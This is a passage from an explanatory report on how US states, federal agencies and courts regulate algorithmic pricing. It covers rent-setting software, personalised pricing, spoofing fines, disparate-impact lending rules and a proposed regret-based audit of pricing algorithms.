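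Several states are seeking limits of their own. RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made their claims pointless, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. But a court refused to dismiss the case, the Illinois Attorney General announced on 2 October (*Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). One landlord, LivCor, has paid the states $7 million and will stop using other landlords' private data to set rents. LivCor's promise matters because the federal settlement binds only RealPage, so a landlord who has made no such promise could look for another program that still pools confidential data.

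It is harder to tell whether rents have fallen. RealPage had to follow the new terms from November 2025, and most American leases last a year, so many tenants have signed only one lease since then. New buildings or a weaker economy could also lower rents. A better test would compare neighbourhoods where many buildings use the software with similar ones where few do. If coordination has ended, the difference in rents should shrink.

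### New York's ban and free speech

New York went further and became the first state to ban rent-setting algorithms. Its law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, barred landlords from setting rents using recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni blocked that provision while the case continues.

Judge Caproni treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the state must therefore show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. Caproni called the decision a "close call". New York has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

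If the ruling stands, states may find it easier to ban landlords from sharing confidential data than to ban software from recommending rents. A ban on sharing confidential data would still protect a supplier that relies on public data, but it would do little about algorithms that learn to coordinate from public prices.

Connecticut has banned similar rent software since 1 January 2026, but only if it uses competitors' non-public data. New Jersey's ban starts on 1 July 2027. Landlords operating in several states may therefore need different versions of the same program.

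### California's law on shared algorithms

California's law applies to every industry and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers a "common pricing algorithm", which Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) defines as one that has at least two users and uses competitor data to set prices or other terms. Unlike the RealPage settlement, the law covers even public competitor data (Alston & Bird, 2025).

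Sharing such an algorithm breaks the law only if the users have agreed to restrain trade or somebody has coerced a business into adopting the recommended price. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) suggests that the new law may therefore forbid little that was previously legal. The law also does not cover the sellers in most of the pricing experiments, who used separate algorithms and never made an agreement. It would not stop a retailer from using its own software to react to a slower rival within the hour.

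The law may still make cheating riskier. Plaintiffs no longer have to present facts that tend to rule out independent conduct before their case can proceed. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million per violation. Adams James and Ohana explain in *AB 325 and SB 763* that the state can instead seek twice the gain or loss. A fine of twice the gain deters a firm only if the firm expects at least an even chance of paying it, so deterrence in California still depends heavily on detection.

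### Prices based on personal data

Other state laws address the use of a customer's own data. The table follows the dates in Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

| State | In force from | Sellers covered | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 10 November 2025 | Most businesses | Must disclose that an algorithm used personal data to set the price |
| Maryland | 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and food delivery services | May not use personal data to charge an individual more for untaxed food |
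| Connecticut | 1 July 2027 | Retailers and delivery services | May not set prices using personal data |
| Connecticut | 1 July 2027 | Other online sellers | Must disclose an increase based on personal data |
| New Jersey | 1 August 2027 | Grocery sellers | May not vary prices using personal data |

New York's legislature has also passed a general ban on personalized pricing, the One Fair Price Act. The governor has until 31 December 2026 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). If she signs it, the ban will take effect 180 days later and replace the disclosure rule.

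All the bans allow some discounts, which makes them easier to evade. Suppose a shop wants to charge some customers $12 and others $9. It could set a price of $12 for everyone and send a $3 coupon to those its algorithm expects to shop around. New Jersey limits this by requiring sellers to publish the conditions for a discount and apply them uniformly. Maryland has broader exceptions for promotions, so a shop there has more room to personalise prices legally.

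Maryland can fine a business up to $10,000 for a violation and $25,000 for a repeat, according to the National Law Review. But the state must first warn the business and give it 45 days to fix the violation, and a business that does so pays no fine for it. The expected penalty for a first offence can therefore be zero, however likely detection is. A shop that obeys from the start gives up profit that a less scrupulous rival can keep earning until the state warns it.

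New Jersey's law is a stronger deterrent because it lets customers sue for three times their losses, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) notes that it's unclear how courts would calculate those losses. New York's legislature removed a private right to sue from its bill before passing it. The American Economic Liberties Project's *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) expresses disappointment at the removal.

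### Whether disclosure helps fair sellers

New York's current law requires a personalised price to carry the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". This could help fair sellers without banning personalised pricing, if customers use the information. Personalised pricing can be more profitable than a single price. A shop that pays $8 for an item and sells it to 100 customers at $10 each makes $200. If it charges half of them $9 and the other half $12, it makes $250.

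The notice might prompt some customers who see the $12 price to look elsewhere. The shop loses $4 of profit for each one who leaves. Personalised pricing stops being worthwhile once more than a quarter of the customers shown $12 leave. The fair shop benefits because it wins some of those customers and its rival has less reason to keep personalising its prices.

But the notice is the same for both prices, so it doesn't show customers whether they are paying more or less than others. A customer offered $9 may leave a shop that was giving a good deal, and a customer charged $12 may assume that the algorithm found a discount. Connecticut's notice will be more useful because it will read "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", although it won't show the size of the increase.

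If nearly every shop displays the notice, customers may also stop noticing it. Disclosure works best when only a few sellers personalise prices and a fair alternative is easy to find. In the Swiss laboratory market, a responsible product kept about 40 per cent of sales when buyers could look up which product was harmful, but those buyers got a definite answer about each product.

Mandatory disclosure has so far fared better in court than New York's ban on rent-setting algorithms. A retail trade association argued that the required notice forced its members to express a misleading opinion, but a federal judge dismissed the claim in October 2025 (Orrick, 2025). States that can't ban a pricing method may therefore still be able to make sellers disclose it.

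Some personalised prices benefit customers. Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* gives the example of a coupon for a product that a customer hasn't bought for months. If the coupon leads to a sale that wouldn't otherwise have happened, both the shop and the customer gain. A shop that stops offering such coupons to avoid legal trouble loses profit without making anyone better off.

### Fines for false orders

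Penalties for spoofing have been much larger, relative to the gain, than the tenants' settlement. In September 2020, JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million, a record for spoofing, over false orders in markets for precious metals and US government debt. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, divided the sum into a $436 million penalty, $312 million for victims and $172 million in surrendered gains.

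The total was more than five times the gain. By the deterrence condition, a trader who expected to pay that much would lose money on average if the chance of punishment was above 19 per cent. But the bank's traders placed false orders for about eight years before the penalty came, and honest rivals had to compete with them during that time.

The fine also didn't threaten JPMorgan's survival, since it amounted to about nine days of the bank's 2019 profit. A penalty can make spoofing unprofitable without removing the offending firm from the market or restoring the business that honest traders lost.

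Penalties in smaller cases vary. The trader Michael Coscia made about $1.4 million in less than three months of 2011 using a program that placed and quickly cancelled large orders. In 2013 he agreed with the CFTC to give up that sum and pay an equal penalty. Paying twice the gain would deter a trader only if the chance of punishment was at least one in two. But Coscia was later sentenced to three years in prison, which deters a person much more than a company. In 2024, TD Securities agreed to pay more than $15 million to resolve a criminal case over a former trader's false orders in US government debt.

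### When nobody told the algorithm to spoof

To prove spoofing, American prosecutors need evidence of the trader's intent. In Coscia's case, the programmer testified about the instructions Coscia had given for the software, which helped the jury infer his intent. Byrd's simulated trader had no such instructions.

An owner who sees that an algorithm is spoofing and keeps using it would have trouble denying intent. Intent is harder to prove when the owner never checks. The CFTC's 2013 guidance requires more than recklessness to prove spoofing, so a firm that rewards its algorithm for profit and avoids examining the algorithm's orders might escape liability for spoofing. It could still face other charges, such as failing to supervise its trading.

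A firm that tests its algorithm for spoofing is at a disadvantage, because if it finds any, it has to stop and give up the profit. Competitors that don't test save the expense and can say they didn't know. The law would protect careful firms better if it required every algorithm owner to test for spoofing and keep the results.

European law relies less on intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation treats an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false signal about supply or demand, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted practice. Regulators can therefore fine a firm for what its algorithm did without proving intent, but a trader who often cancels honest orders may also have to explain them.

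### American lenders lose a federal rule

One universal constraint is weakening in American credit markets. For decades, regulators applied a *disparate-impact* standard to lenders. A policy that treated everyone alike could still be illegal if it disproportionately excluded a protected group, unless the lender had a good business reason for it and no less discriminatory policy would have served the same purpose. This gave lenders a reason to test their algorithms' results as well as the input data.

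In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to reduce their enforcement of disparate-impact rules. The regulator of national banks stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the main credit discrimination law doesn't cover it. The housing department proposed to delete its own disparate-impact rules in January 2026, though deliberate discrimination remains illegal.

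A lender that still tests its results for disparities between groups may now be under a constraint that its rivals don't share. For example, an algorithm might consider what type of college a borrower attended, which slightly improves its predictions but makes it reject many more Black applicants. If the lender drops that information, it has a few more defaults than a rival that keeps using it. The loss is small if another measure predicts defaults almost as well. The lender may even earn more if the algorithm was wrongly rejecting good borrowers.

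Lenders seldom publish their fairness tests, so outsiders can't easily count how many have stopped testing. Many have reasons to continue. State law still applies to some of them, and in July 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest over claims including that its lending algorithm harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. A future federal government could also restore the old policy. Borrowers can generally sue under the credit law for up to five years, though a lender that relied on an official rule in good faith has a defence.

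A lender with many customers in states such as Massachusetts therefore has more to lose by dropping its tests than one that operates elsewhere. If testing is expensive and the rule survives only in some states, constrained lenders may end up concentrated in those states.

### What officials can check

The table compares how five of these rules work.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What officials examine | Penalty compared with gain | What happens if it lapses |
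|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal RealPage settlement | One software supplier | Code and data | No damages | Antitrust law remains, but inspections end |
| California's algorithm law | Users and suppliers in every industry | Agreement or coercion | Up to twice the gain or loss | Older antitrust law remains |
| Maryland's food-price law | Large food shops and delivery services | Use of personal data | Possibly nothing for a first offence | Sellers may personalise prices again |
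| American spoofing law | All traders on regulated derivatives exchanges | Orders and intent | More than five times the gain in the record case | General bans on manipulation remain |
| Federal disparate-impact rules | All lenders | Outcomes and their justification | Varies by case | Ban on deliberate discrimination remains |

None of the three pricing rules in the table includes a test of the resulting prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, by Jason Hartline and two co-authors, proposes such a test, which would audit a pricing algorithm using its own records. For each price the seller charged, the audit takes all the periods with that price and calculates how much more the seller would have earned by charging a different one, given what its rivals charged at the time. The average shortfall is called *calibrated regret*.

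In the earlier pricing example, the regret is zero when both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.47. When both charge 1.92, each earns 0.34 per potential buyer but could have earned 0.41 by undercutting the other, so the regret is 0.07 in every period and doesn't shrink as the sellers gain experience. An algorithm designed only to earn as much as possible in each period would have cut its price.

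Because the audit doesn't require evidence of an agreement or anyone's intentions, it could detect coordination between independent algorithms, which California's law would miss. If both sellers must submit to audits, an owner also has less reason to drop a constraint to try to restore high prices.

A seller might cheat by exaggerating its costs. In the example, each unit costs 1, but a price of 1.92 would look competitive if the seller claimed a cost of about 1.53. Hartline and two colleagues acknowledged this problem in a 2025 paper and suggested that regulators limit the costs they will accept. If the regulator accepted claims of up to 1.20, both sellers would fail the audit at 1.92 but could still pass by coordinating at about 1.65, so the audit would reduce the overcharge without eliminating it.

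The regulator also needs to know how many customers would have bought at other prices. In the original proposal, the algorithm must occasionally try every possible price and record how likely it was to choose each one. The 2025 paper relaxes this requirement. A large retailer can spread these price experiments over millions of sales, but a shop with a few sales a day might take years to collect enough data for a reliable result.

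### Vague laws and small firms

In *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (2026), Eliza Terziev and Max Gulker of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticise the new rent laws as vague and fragmented. They argue that suppliers and landlords can't be sure what the laws allow, and that an algorithm's effect depends on its data and purpose. California's law has a similar weakness because it doesn't define "coerces", so a supplier might not know whether repeated reminders to accept a recommended price would count as coercion.

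A vague law can hurt the firms that most want to obey it. Suppose a landlord's software has a forecasting feature that is legal and worth $50,000 a year. A cautious landlord may switch it off because its lawyers can't rule out a lawsuit, while a less scrupulous rival keeps both that feature and an illegal one. The law's vagueness then adds $50,000 a year to the cautious landlord's cost of complying. A list of permitted practices would avoid this, though suppliers would then look for harmful practices that the list failed to exclude.

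The cost of compliance, like that of a compulsory audit, burdens small firms most. Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to list every pricing tool they use, check its data and compare it with each state's rules. Maryland exempts food shops smaller than 15,000 square feet but has no such exemption for delivery services.

Limits on pooled data make it harder for new landlords to forecast demand. A landlord with 50,000 apartments can use its own records, but one with a single new building has hardly any. As an exception, the RealPage settlement lets owners without two years of suitable records use another owner's private data from a different metropolitan area, though two competing buildings may not use the same data. A new landlord can therefore still use the software, but its forecasts are based on tenants in another city, while its largest competitors can use data on their own tenants nearby.
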